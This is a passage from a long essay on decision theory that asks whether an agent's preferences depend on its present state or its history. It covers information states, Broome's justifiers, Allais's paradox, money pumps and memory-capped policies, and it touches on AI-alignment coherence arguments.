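Either method would bring the first coin toss back into the state. If the agent saw its reward, the test "name heads, and receive a reward" would have a prediction of 1 or 0 depending on the first toss. The same method would work for any other reward, so the standard would no longer distinguish preferences about states from preferences about histories. If a croupier pays the agent for a correct answer, someone or something must have kept track of the first toss, so the surroundings contain a record of it. But if the reward is only a number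 that describes what the agent wants, adding it to the observations makes the state depend on the agent's goals.

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, include rewards deliberately. Their information state is a summary of the history that meets two conditions:

- For every action, it gives the same expected reward as the complete history.
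- For every action, it gives the same probabilities for its own next value as the complete history.

They prove that dynamic programming on such a summary finds a policy as good as any that uses the complete history. An information state can contain less than a predictive state. Suppose a television in the robot's room is showing a film. Remembering the plot helps predict what will appear on the screen, but if the reward depends only on where the robot is, the information state can leave the film out. An information state can also contain more than a predictive state. In the coin example, it has to include the first toss.

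Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, point out that an agent loses nothing by relying on its own memory if that memory meets the two conditions. A record of the last few observations often doesn't meet them. For example, an agent that remembers only the last three tosses has forgotten the first by the time it has to answer.

Bisimulation applies similar conditions to states that a model already has. It merges two states if every action gives the same expected reward in both and the same probability of moving to each class of merged states. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes bisimulation as very restrictive because these conditions must hold even under policies that the agent would never follow.

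Merging too many states can require unlimited memory. In a four-state example from Allen and colleagues, an agent enters one of two merged states and can stay there by repeating an action. To predict what the other action will do, it must remember where it came from, however long ago that was. But if a state had to predict only the next state, all states could be merged into one, because the next state would always be the same. Something else, such as observations or rewards, has to determine what the state must predict.

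| Kind of state | What it has to predict | Does it include the first toss? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal state | Future observations, in a process without actions | No |
| Predictive state | Future observations under every course of action | No |
| Information state | Expected reward and its own next value | Yes |
| Bisimulation class of complete histories | Expected reward and the next class | Yes |

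Haskell describes his merged histories as effectively an information state for evaluating preferences. Such a state includes whatever past facts the preference needs, so we can't use it to show that a preference is history-based. Causal states and predictive states do work for this purpose if the observations don't include the reward.

### Notebooks, safes and the agent's memory

Suppose someone writes the result of the first toss in a notebook and leaves it beside the machine. The test "open the notebook, and read heads" now has a prediction of 1 or 0, depending on the toss, so there are two predictive states. There are two even if nobody ever opens the notebook, because the definition covers every possible course of action. The agent's preference is now state-based, although what it wants hasn't changed.

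Locking the notebook in a safe the agent can never open makes the preference history-based again, and giving the agent the combination makes it state-based. If the safe opens by itself in a hundred years, the classification depends on how far ahead the predictions must reach. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that causal states are minimal for predicting futures of every length, and that a summary that only has to predict the next few observations may be simpler.

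If someone could observe every particle, the state would be the microstate, which Shalizi and Moore describe as its own causal state. Under reversible laws, the collapse argument would then apply again.

The agent's own memory complicates this further, because the agent can reliably name the first toss only if it remembers the result or keeps a note. An experimenter could then learn the result by asking the agent or reading the note. If the agent's brain counts as part of the system, any preference about the past that the agent can reliably act on depends on a recorded fact, so the standard classifies that preference as state-based. The coin agent's preference is history-based only if we exclude the agent's memory from the system.

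### How close is close enough

Past events often have tiny effects on the future. Suppose the first toss wears the coin slightly, so that every later toss has a 50.1% chance of heads if the first was heads and 50% if it was tails. The exact definition now gives two predictive states, although nobody would notice the difference in ten tosses.

We could ignore differences below some tolerance, but we would need to decide what the tolerance applies to. The two histories are nearly equivalent for predicting a single toss, because the chance of heads differs by only 0.1 percentage points. Over a million tosses, the expected number of heads differs by 1,000, twice the typical random variation of about 500, so the histories are no longer nearly equivalent.

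With a tolerance, there may also be several equally good ways to group the histories into classes. If predictions within 0.1 percentage points count as the same, 50% matches 50.1% and 50.1% matches 50.2%, but 50% doesn't match 50.2%. The proof of uniqueness therefore no longer applies.

Subramanian and colleagues calculate a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by using an approximate information state. They allow an error of up to ε in the expected reward at each step and up to δ in predicting the next state. The possible loss grows with the number of steps. If ε is 0.01, δ is zero and the process lasts ten steps, the estimated value of any situation is wrong by at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A policy based on these estimates loses at most twice that, or 0.2, compared with the best policy. An engineer can choose ε and δ by deciding how much reward she is willing to lose, but this method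 doesn't give her a tolerance that is independent of the agent's goals.

### Definite answers to chosen questions

Control theorists have long treated the state as relative to a problem. Witsenhausen (1976), in *Some Remarks on the Concept of State*, starts with a system with only its inputs and outputs given, so the theorist has to construct the state. Traditionally, a state had to contain enough information to work out how future inputs would affect outputs. *A Dynamic Program for a Team of Two Agents with Nested Information* (2021) uses conditions from Witsenhausen to check that a newly constructed state meets this requirement. Subramanian and colleagues instead require the state to contain enough information to evaluate performance, and they find a hint of this idea in Witsenhausen's paper.

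The two requirements can lead to different states. *Optimal Performance of Feedback Control Systems with Limited Communication over Noisy Channels* notes that a system can have several information states, in a broader sense of the term, and that some are not sufficient for evaluating performance. According to *Information States in Control Theory* (2014), an engineer who switches from a standard objective to a risk-sensitive one needs a different information state, although the physical system is the same.

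In Shalizi and Moore's account, an observer first chooses which variables to measure, depending on her instruments and interests. If their present values don't predict their future values as well as the history does, she adds variables until they do. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been in before, but an observer who measures its present magnetization can ignore that history. The observer also removes any distinctions that don't affect the predictions. Once she has chosen the initial variables, the physical dynamics determine which causal states she ends up with.

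They also propose comparing descriptions by their efficiency, which is the information a state shares with the future divided by the total information in the state. For a cubic centimeter of argon measured every millisecond, the internal energy contains 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 are shared with the future, so its efficiency is 0.87. The microstate contains about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and its efficiency is only about 0.5 even over a nanosecond. But this measure doesn't identify a preferred question, because it doesn't exclude records. A permanent record of the first coin toss contains one bit and predicts its own future perfectly, so its efficiency is 1.

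Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that even whether something is an agent may depend on choices of this kind. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behavior to pursue them. To apply this definition, an observer must decide where the boundary lies, which variables could be causes, what counts as pursuing a goal, and which changes count as adapting. They call these decisions a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° could be said to have that temperature as its goal. Ruling this out requires a further principle, such as attributing goals only when they help explain the system's behavior.

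The boundary matters most for predictive states. Suppose the coin agent keeps a note of the first toss in its pocket. If the boundary is the agent's skin, the note is part of its surroundings and its preference is state-based. Counting the pocket as part of the agent leaves no record in the surroundings and makes the preference history-based. The classification changes although the person, the note and the wish are all the same, so it doesn't help to reply that moving the boundary only picks out a different agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply to their own argument and answer that the argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

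An answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A seated passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometers an hour relative to the track, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one to the other. Abel and colleagues have no comparable rule for converting between their frames, and they acknowledge that they have neither a formal definition of a frame nor a proof of their claim. Predictive states are better defined, because two people who agree on the boundary, the observations, the possible actions and how far ahead to predict will also agree on which histories to merge. If they disagree about the coin agent, they can trace the disagreement to something specific, such as the note in its pocket. To settle it, they would need a reason to prefer one frame, and Abel and colleagues leave open which reasons are defensible.

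## Which differences between outcomes are allowed to count

A fact about the past could also count as part of the state if it gives the agent a good reason to prefer one thing to another. By this standard, a promise the agent made at the front door is part of the state, but the number of steps it took to reach the hall is not. The standard comes from a debate in decision theory about how finely to describe outcomes, the things an agent may end up with. Any set of choices looks consistent if outcomes are described finely enough, just as any policy is optimal if enough memory is added to the state.

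### A polite guest and a regretful gambler

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something besides the choices, such as her goals, values or norms. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, credits Sen with the example of a guest who picks one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the big apple and the small one, she politely takes the small one. Her choices go in a circle, like those of Yudkowsky's pizza diner.

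The circle disappears if taking the big apple counts as two outcomes, one polite and one greedy:

big apple, politely ≻ orange ≻ small apple ≻ big apple, greedily

Here ≻ means "is preferred to". When the guest is eating the apple, whatever makes eating it greedy is already in the past, like the door in the two-door example.

*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) also discusses a different kind of example from Sen, in which a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would decline if he offered her a choice of tea or cocaine. She would learn something about his way of life from the second offer. That is a fact about the present, so few people would object to including it in the outcome.

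Some philosophers defend expected utility against a puzzle from the French economist Allais by describing outcomes in more detail. In the puzzle, an urn contains 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of old francs.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 0 |
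| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe option in the first choice and the risky option in the second. This combination violates expected utility theory. Within each choice the last column is the same for both options, so both choices depend on whether 0.11u(100) is greater than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0).

The defense is that ball 11 leads to a different outcome in each choice. In the first choice, someone who gambles and gets nothing will regret giving up a guaranteed 100 million. In the second, she would probably have got nothing anyway, so she has less to regret. If "0 with regret" and "0 without regret" are different outcomes, Allais's choices no longer violate the axiom.

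Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that on this approach "no longer is zero the same as zero". Baccelli and Mongin also quote Amos Tversky's 1975 warning that if theorists can interpret outcomes however they like, they can always satisfy the axioms, but the theory is then empty, both as a description of behavior and as advice.

Baccelli and Mongin add that the defense is incomplete, because someone who plays safe and draws ball 5 may regret missing 500 million. When they worked out the defense using existing theories of regret and disappointment, they could keep the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

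### Broome's argument

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome asked what limit would keep the axioms from being empty. His example is Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because staying home when he could go mountaineering would be cowardly. He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains would be cultured, not cowardly.

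Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, and Mamou both reconstruct the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Maurice's preferences seem reasonable, but they go in a circle, so they appear to violate transitivity.
2. We can remove the circle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Maurice likes staying home without cowardice best and staying home as a coward least.
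3. The same method works for anyone. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C". Transitivity then rules out no pattern of choices.
4. To give transitivity some content, we have to treat some differences as irrelevant. Either they don't make two outcomes distinct, or rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between the outcomes.
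5. Both limits imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, and not only because they conflict with others.

Broome's principle is that two outcomes are different exactly when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying home would be cowardly, Maurice has a justifier. Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could buy Volkswagen. The other shares on offer don't affect what Fiat will earn, so Herb seems to have no justifier for splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes.

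Broome thinks it makes little difference whether we merge two outcomes or require indifference between them. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz prefers an approach like the second. It keeps the simple rule of maximizing expected utility and limits the utility function. He grants that economists may find it more convenient to define utility only over material goods and change the rule instead.

Broome's principle would restore some predictions about behavior. In the building with ten doors, a rational agent with no good reason to care about the door would again choose the same room from every door, unless it was indifferent between the rooms. The principle would also exclude most of the utility functions in Shah's recipe, because nothing makes it rational to prefer one random series of twitches to another.

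However, the principle separates rational preferences from irrational ones, not state-based preferences from history-based ones. If a past event justifies a preference, the event becomes part of the outcome, and the preference is state-based. If the event doesn't justify the preference, the preference is irrational, so no rational preference is history-based.

### Reasons before axioms

Many decision theorists accept moderate Humeanism, a view named after David Hume. On this view, people may rationally want anything, as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either accept every pattern of choices as rational or admit that rationality also restricts what people may want.

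If only some differences between outcomes are allowed to count, we have to judge which ones give reasons for preference before we can apply the axioms. Whether Yudkowsky's pizza diner wasted his penny depends on whether he could rationally want to make the waiter run back and forth. We can't use a theorem about consistent preferences to decide that, because we need the answer before we can list the outcomes the theorem applies to.

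It can be hard to judge whether a difference is a justifier. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to see real ones. If feeling silly is a justifier, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat seems to be one too. If it isn't, Maurice may wonder why he should ignore something that matters to him. Filipović thinks Broome would need a list of rationally permitted feelings. He adds that what counts as cowardly depends partly on culture, so the same preferences could be rational in one place and irrational in another.

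Baccelli and Mongin find another ambiguity in Broome's phrase "makes it rational". It could mean that the guest's choices make sense given that she wants to be polite, or that politeness is itself appropriate in her situation. Only the second reading requires a judgment about what people should care about, but the first is much less restrictive.

A modeler could also leave politeness out of the outcome. Baccelli and Mongin discuss a model in which a guest prefers larger pieces of cake but follows a rule against taking the largest. She takes the middle piece when offered three, and the smallest when offered only the two smaller ones. The outcome is just the piece of cake. But a modeler can invent a rule for any behavior, so someone would still have to decide which rules are acceptable.

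### Leaving it to the agent

The philosopher James Dreier objected in 1996 that a possible justification for a preference may not be the agent's own reason for it. He would ask whether Maurice cares that staying home means turning down the mountains. Maurice's preferences may be rational if he does care, but they are irrational if he simply hadn't noticed that they went in a circle.

Dreier argues that transitivity still rules out some preferences. Maurice prefers staying home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine it, and if he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent.

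Mamou objects that Mauricette would fail this test. She makes the same choices as Maurice, but she makes them because visiting Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She might prefer mountaineering to staying home even if cowardice played no part, yet she seems as rational as Maurice. Dreier could reply that her test should be about Rome, since that is the outcome she splits. She should prefer Rome without homesickness to staying home. Mamou anticipates this kind of reply and answers that agents would then have to make many more imaginary comparisons to show they are rational.

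More seriously, Herb can pass the test. Filipović points out that Herb may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to Volkswagen. And since Dreier's extra comparisons are never real choices, the test rules out no behavior and at most restricts what an agent might say about those comparisons.

Pettit (1991), in *Decision Theory and Folk Psychology*, counts outcomes as different if they differ in a property the agent desires or wants to avoid. In Mamou's example, John wants to see a film tonight, but going would disappoint his mother, so the same prospect has one property he wants and another he doesn't. Pettit concludes that decision theory depends on our everyday understanding of what moves people, because without it we can't tell which outcomes are the same. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this test differs in practice from asking what the agent prefers, since the properties are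 the reasons for the preferences.

If the two-door agent cares which door it used, Dreier and Pettit would both count the door as part of the outcome. The state would then contain everything in the agent's preference memory, so no sincerely held preference would be history-based.

Mamou accepts that the agent's concerns should determine the description but thinks that choosing it falls outside decision theory. Theorists already assume that a description includes everything the agent cares about. Without this assumption, an agent could blame every inconsistency on a poor description, and nobody could identify a mistake in its reasoning. Mamou therefore proposes a separate theory of how to represent a decision. Filipović replies that if this theory allows whatever the agent finds relevant, Herb's preferences will pass again, and otherwise it will need its own standard.

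### Risks already borne

The same disagreement arises when an agent makes choices in sequence. Suppose the agent in Allais's problem draws a ball first. If the number is between 12 and 100, the game ends and pays 100 million in one version and nothing in the other. If it is between 1 and 11, the agent chooses between a certain 100 million and a gamble that pays 500 million unless the ball is number 11.

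An agent with Allais's preferences plans to take the certain prize in the first version and the gamble in the second. But when it has to choose, the options and probabilities are the same in both. The versions differ only in what the agent would have won if it had drawn a higher number. The agent is in the same position as the two-door agent in the hall.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, requires the agent to choose the same way in both versions. At each point in a decision tree, the agent must behave as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem, and its choices must depend only on the available consequences. These requirements imply the independence axiom. Suppose you have some chance of choosing between A and B, and will otherwise get C. Once you reach the choice, C is no longer possible, so you should choose as if it never had been. Mixing A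 and B with C therefore can't change which of them you prefer. Hammond proves that if your behavior is also continuous, you must be maximizing expected utility.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the requirement to ignore the path. He agrees that a risk is gone once it fails to materialize, but says that the agent has borne it and that it can still matter, just as lunch may affect what a person wants for dinner. Machina's agent follows its original plan, so it never has to reverse a decision.

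Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that preferences for fairness raise similar questions. Suppose a father has one concert ticket and two daughters who want it equally. He would rather toss a coin than just give the ticket to one of them. The elder daughter wins the toss, and he can now give her the ticket or toss again. If he ignores the first toss, he faces the same choice as before and should toss again, and so on forever. Most people would say that the first toss gives him a good reason to stop.

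However, if consequences can include any past risk, Hammond's requirement no longer rules anything out. The two versions of Allais's problem then offer different consequences, such as "100 million after risking the loss of 100 million" and "100 million after risking nothing much". Wentworth's theorem lost its content in the same way once paths no longer merged. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) draws the related conclusion that if an agent values certain risks for their own sake, we can't show that its behavior in such sequences is irrational.

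Money pumps also depend on how finely we describe outcomes. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to stay home instead. The trader then offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying home would now be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he started with, even though his preferences between finely described outcomes were transitive throughout.

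Broome considers this trade unfair because the last offer makes staying home worse, which is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him. Filipović answers that the trader has no information that Maurice lacks. He argues that if transitive preferences don't protect Maurice from such trades, money pumps can't show why finely described preferences should be transitive.

Filipović would count something as an outcome only if an agent can choose or exchange it whatever the alternatives are, such as a trip to Rome. He accepts that reasonable people will then sometimes have circular preferences, and that transitivity is not required in every situation. But even these coarse outcomes can include the past. In an example he takes from Dreier, $100 stolen is a different outcome from $100 received as a gift.

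### Differences that an optimizer would notice

In a 2019 discussion of Ngo's essay on coherence, Wei Dai suggested a limit on which differences count that doesn't require judging what is rational. He was trying to rescue Yudkowsky's argument, which he took to be that training, or any other optimization process that produces an agent, tends to correct behavior that is a loss by that process's standards.

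Wei Dai therefore proposed treating two trajectories as the same outcome if no optimization process in our part of the universe is likely to distinguish between them. For example, a robot that twitches left or right ten times can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If no optimization process is likely to distinguish between these sequences, they all belong to the same outcome, other things being equal. A utility function over outcomes then can't favor one sequence over another, so Shah's recipe no longer works.

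Under this proposal, an indifferent robot can still follow any of the sequences, as long as it gives up nothing it values. The proposal only implies that a robot that values money won't pay a penny to follow one sequence rather than another.

Ngo replied with Shah's point that claims about which AIs people would build rest on empirical facts. He added that if we rely on such facts, coherence arguments don't help much. Shah joined the discussion and said that "intelligence implies expected utility maximization" is true but vacuous.

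Wei Dai's premise might still be true, but some evidence suggests that the pressure toward consistency can be weak. Filipović cites a 2016 review of more than 100 studies of people who violated axioms of rationality. The review found no evidence that anyone had money-pumped them. Training may be much stricter than the situations in those studies, but that is also an empirical question.

Wei Dai's grouping also depends on what else exists. If a choreographer began training robots to perform a particular sequence of twitches, that sequence would become a separate outcome for every robot, including those she had never seen. The grouping can take the past into account too. People are likely to distinguish a world in which someone kept a promise from one in which he broke it, so those trajectories remain separate.

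In the comments on his essay, Shah considered whether it would help to assume that an AI has preferences over states of the world. He pointed out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies equally to states and histories, so limiting it to states is an additional assumption. He also doubted that the assumption would be enough, unless the states were very coarse and included only features that humans care about.

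### An objective state or a shared one

Broome ties justifiers to goodness, so a difference counts if it makes an outcome better or worse. If some things are good whatever anyone thinks, his principle could give an objective description of the state. It would also avoid a weakness of predictive states, because a promise can give someone the same reason to act whether its only written record is on a table or in a locked safe. But philosophers have long disagreed about whether goodness is objective, and the axioms of decision theory can't settle this.

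Even without objective goodness, people can agree on which differences count. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Most chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option was described as 400 people dying, most chose a one-third chance that nobody would die. Both versions offered the same two options. Mamou notes that calling these choices inconsistent assumes that people care only about the numbers of lives and deaths. Most people would agree that the wording shouldn't count, but that the difference between stealing $100 and receiving it as a gift should. They agree much less about Maurice's silliness or the man who likes to make waiters run.

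If two people agree on which differences matter, that is enough for them to list the same outcomes and check whether someone's choices are consistent. If they disagree about the two-door agent, they can ask whether the door gives it a reason to prefer one of the rooms.

But we can't predict which differences an agent will respond to from either a shared standard or an objective one. The two-door agent may have no good reason to choose room A after using the front door, but it will still go there. To predict that an AI won't go around in circles, we need evidence that its preferences don't depend on differences people consider pointless, not just an argument that going around in circles would be pointless.

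## Limiting how much memory may be added

Capping the memory limits how many differences between pasts can affect utility, but leaves the modeler free to choose which ones. Utility may depend only on what the agent observes now and on a memory with at most m possible states. If m is small, some policies do not maximize any utility function of this kind, so the claim that an agent maximizes utility again rules out some behavior.

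### Counting policies

Suppose that at each of five steps, an agent sees a light and then presses the left or the right button. The light is red or green at random, and the agent's presses don't affect it. There are 2 possible color sequences by the first step, 4 by the second and 32 by the fifth, which makes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 situations in which the agent must choose. A history-dependent policy picks a button for each situation, so there are 2⁶², or about 4.6 quintillion, such policies.

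*My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 2013) defines a policy with limited memory as a rule that takes the present observation and memory state and gives an action and the next memory state. With two colors and m memory states, the rule covers 2m cases. Each case has 2m possible outputs, because there are two buttons and m possible next states. If the starting memory state is fixed, there are therefore (2m)²ᵐ rules.

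| Memory states | Rules | Different policies over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 256 | 148 |
| 3 | 46,656 | 11,500 |
| No limit | No limit | About 4.6 quintillion |

For two and three states, the numbers in the last column are smaller than those in the middle column because some rules lead to the same behavior. For example, two rules may differ only in what they do in a memory state that the agent never enters.

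Now let the reward at each step depend on the color, the memory state and the button, and let the memory record only colors. The policies that some such reward makes uniquely optimal are exactly those that a machine with m memory states can carry out:

- **Any such machine has a reward that favors it.** The modeler gives 1 point for the button the machine would press and 0 for the other. This is Shah's recipe with the memory state in place of the full history. Any other policy presses a different button after some sequence of colors, so its expected total is lower.
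- **Any uniquely optimal policy fits such a machine.** The presses affect neither the later colors nor the memory, so the agent does best by taking the highest reward available at each step. If only one policy is optimal, only one button is best for each combination of color and memory state that can arise. The policy therefore depends on nothing else.

If the presses did affect what came later, the best button could also depend on how many steps remained, so the machine might need a clock as well.

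A cap of three memory states excludes some very simple behavior, such as pressing left three times and then right twice whatever the colors. If the light stays red, the machine has to be in a different memory state at each of the first three steps, or it would loop and never press right. It then needs a fourth state to press right.

The claim weakens as m grows. With seven memory states, the machine can carry out at most 14¹⁴ policies (about 11 quadrillion), which is still less than 0.3% of the total. With 31, it can carry out every policy, because there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible sequences of earlier colors to remember. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) makes the general point that a policy with enough memory can imitate any history-dependent policy over a finite number of steps. A cap at least as large as the number of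 possible histories therefore rules out no policies. But if the process lasts ten steps, there are 1,023 possible sequences of earlier colors, and a machine with 31 memory states can carry out only a minute share of the policies.

### Rewards that ignore the action

The limit is much stricter if rewards cannot depend on the action. In the example with the light, the agent's presses would then not affect its total reward, so all policies would tie and none could be uniquely optimal under any cap.

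Wentworth's example with three rooms, one move and 27 policies is less extreme. Suppose the memory can record only something about the starting room.

| Memory states | Uniquely optimal policies if rewards may depend on the action | Uniquely optimal policies if utility depends only on the final room and the memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 21 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 |

With two memory states, the modeler can sort the starting rooms into two groups and give each group its own favorite final room. This excludes only the six policies that lead from each of the three starting rooms to a different final room.

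These numbers also depend on what the memory may record. If it could record whether the agent made the move a given policy prescribes, two memory states would be enough to make any of the 27 policies uniquely optimal. Someone who wants to exclude rewards for actions therefore has to keep actions out of the memory too. If rewards for actions are allowed, even the strictest cap doesn't exclude a robot that twitches at every step, because that takes only one memory state.

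### When memory is costly

Economists use memory states to model people's limited ability to follow complicated rules. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies two players who play the same game forever. In each round, they get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. Each player chooses a machine with finitely many states, whose next state depends on its current state and the opponent's last move. Players prefer machines with a higher average payoff and, when payoffs are equal, machines with fewer states.

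Rubinstein notes that merely requiring the machines to be finite still leaves a wide range of equilibrium payoffs, including full cooperation. For instance, both players can use a two-state machine that cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever.

The preference for fewer states removes this equilibrium. While both machines cooperate, neither enters its punishing state, so either player can drop that state without lowering their payoff. But the remaining machine always cooperates, so an opponent can earn 3 a round by defecting. Rubinstein proves that full cooperation can't be the outcome of any solution to his model. In every solution, either both players always defect, or they take turns being the only defector in a pattern that gives both an average above zero. If they alternate every round, each averages 1.

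A hard cap on memory can allow cooperation that the standard theory rules out. In a prisoner's dilemma with exactly 100 rounds, that theory predicts that both players defect in every round. Neyman points out in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that writing down the number of strategies in this game would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books. A machine with fewer than 100 states can't cooperate with a steady cooperator for 99 rounds and then defect in the last, because it can't count to 100. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* shows that cooperation can survive much larger caps too, as long as one player's cap grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds and neither cap is smaller than the number of rounds.

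These models make definite predictions that would not follow if memory were unlimited. But the predictions depend on assumptions about payoffs and equilibrium as well as on the cap or penalty on memory, so they don't show what a cap alone implies about an agent.

### Choosing from a list

Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, counts the memory states a person needs in order to choose from a list of options she sees one at a time. He adapts the Myhill–Nerode test to show that the minimum number of states equals the number of classes of partial lists she must tell apart while still undecided.

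The simplest rule is to take the first option that is good enough, or the last one on the list if none is. This needs only one state, because while the chooser is still looking, it doesn't matter what she has rejected. Choosing the best of n possible options takes n − 1 states, or 99 for 100 possible flights. She has to remember the best option so far, unless it is the best of all, in which case she can stop.

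Salant's main result is that the order of the list affects any rule with fewer than n − 1 states. He mentions a 1981 internal study at American Airlines in which travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53% of the time. If a person can use only a few states, the best rule is to take the first option that is good enough, by a standard that changes with what she has already seen. Rules that ignore the order but don't follow a ranking, such as taking the second-best option out of politeness, need more than n − 1 states.

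This creates a problem for caps on memory. A traveler who wants the best flight has a Markov preference and needs memory only to satisfy it, like the agents that had to remember an invisible path across a grid. If we capped her own memory at 50 states, her behavior would violate the cap even though her preference requires no memory. In the example with the light, the memory the preference required was the same as the memory the agent needed to satisfy it, because the agent had nothing else to find out.

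An agent that wants only to reach a goal can still need a lot of memory. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2023) describes a family of tasks in which the agent has to be certain of reaching the goal without knowing which of several environments it is in. With 20 environments and 40 states, every successful policy needs at least 1,024 memory states.

### How many choices could refute the claim

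Counting policies shows how much a claim rules out, but not how easily an observer could discover that it is false. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 ways to pick one option from each menu. Only 24 follow from a strict ranking of the options. *The number of boundedly rational choices on four elements* compares less demanding theories by the share of possible choice patterns that each can explain.

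In *Learnability and rationality of choice*, Kalai (2003) measures how many examples an observer needs to predict a person's other choices with little error. For choices that follow a ranking of N options, this number grows at most in proportion to N. Kalai proves that this is the best possible result among classes of choice rules that don't single out particular options. If a person could choose independently from every menu, examples from some menus wouldn't help the observer predict choices from the others.

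Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler let a person use several rankings, with a different one for each group of menus. This is much like adding memory, because an agent can have a different ranking in each memory state, and it has the same weakness. With as many rankings as options, the theory can explain any choices, since each option can come first in one of them.

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, imagine a theorist who designs a questionnaire to protect her own theory. Each question offers two gambles whose payoffs depend on which of several possible conditions holds. They measure a theory's flexibility by the length of the longest questionnaire for which it could explain every possible set of answers, a number called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. They assume throughout that people don't mind risk as such.

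For expected utility, this number grows in proportion to the number of conditions. With ten conditions, 11 questions are enough to make a refutation possible. Choquet expected utility, in which the weights people give to events need not add up as probabilities do, requires more than 250 questions for ten conditions. In max–min expected utility, a person considers several probability distributions and judges each gamble by the worst of them. With three or more conditions, no questionnaire is long enough to guarantee that some answers would refute this theory. Basu and Echenique add that counting a theory's adjustable parameters isn't enough to tell how flexible it is, because some theories with one parameter are infinitely flexible.

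The same measure applies to the agent with the light. A cap of three memory states allows 11,500 policies, fewer than the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns that 14 left-or-right choices can form. So if an observer restarts the agent as often as necessary and checks its choices after any 14 different color sequences, some patterns would refute the claim. With two memory states, 8 choices are enough, and with one, 3 are enough. Without a cap, she could check all 62 situations and never find a violation.

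### The choice of events

How much a cap on memory restricts the agent depends on what the modeler lets it observe. If a clock hangs beside the light, the agent sees one of ten combinations of color and time, so even with one memory state it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible policies instead of four. With the clock, pressing left three times and then right takes no memory. If a screen shows every color so far, one memory state is enough for all 4.6 quintillion policies, because the observations contain the information that memory would otherwise have to store.

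The cap has a similar loophole in the ten-door building. A modeler who can add only one yes-or-no fact can still make any of the 1,024 policies uniquely optimal. The fact records whether the agent used one of the doors after which that policy picks room A. The cap has no effect because the memory receives the exact door as one event and can sort the ten doors in any way.

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* treats the event labels read by a reward machine as knowledge supplied by the user. If the user has none, the labeling function can return the whole transition (the old state, the action and the new state). A designer who wants a smaller machine can instead define more specific events, such as "reached the office with coffee", and have the labeling function detect them.

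The number of memory states a rule needs also depends on how the machine's output is defined. Salant's rule of taking the first option that is good enough needs one state because the machine may output the current option. If its output could depend only on its memory state, as in Rubinstein's model, the same rule would need four states for four options. Two researchers who fully agree about a person's behavior can therefore disagree about whether it exceeds a cap of three states.

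### Which cap?

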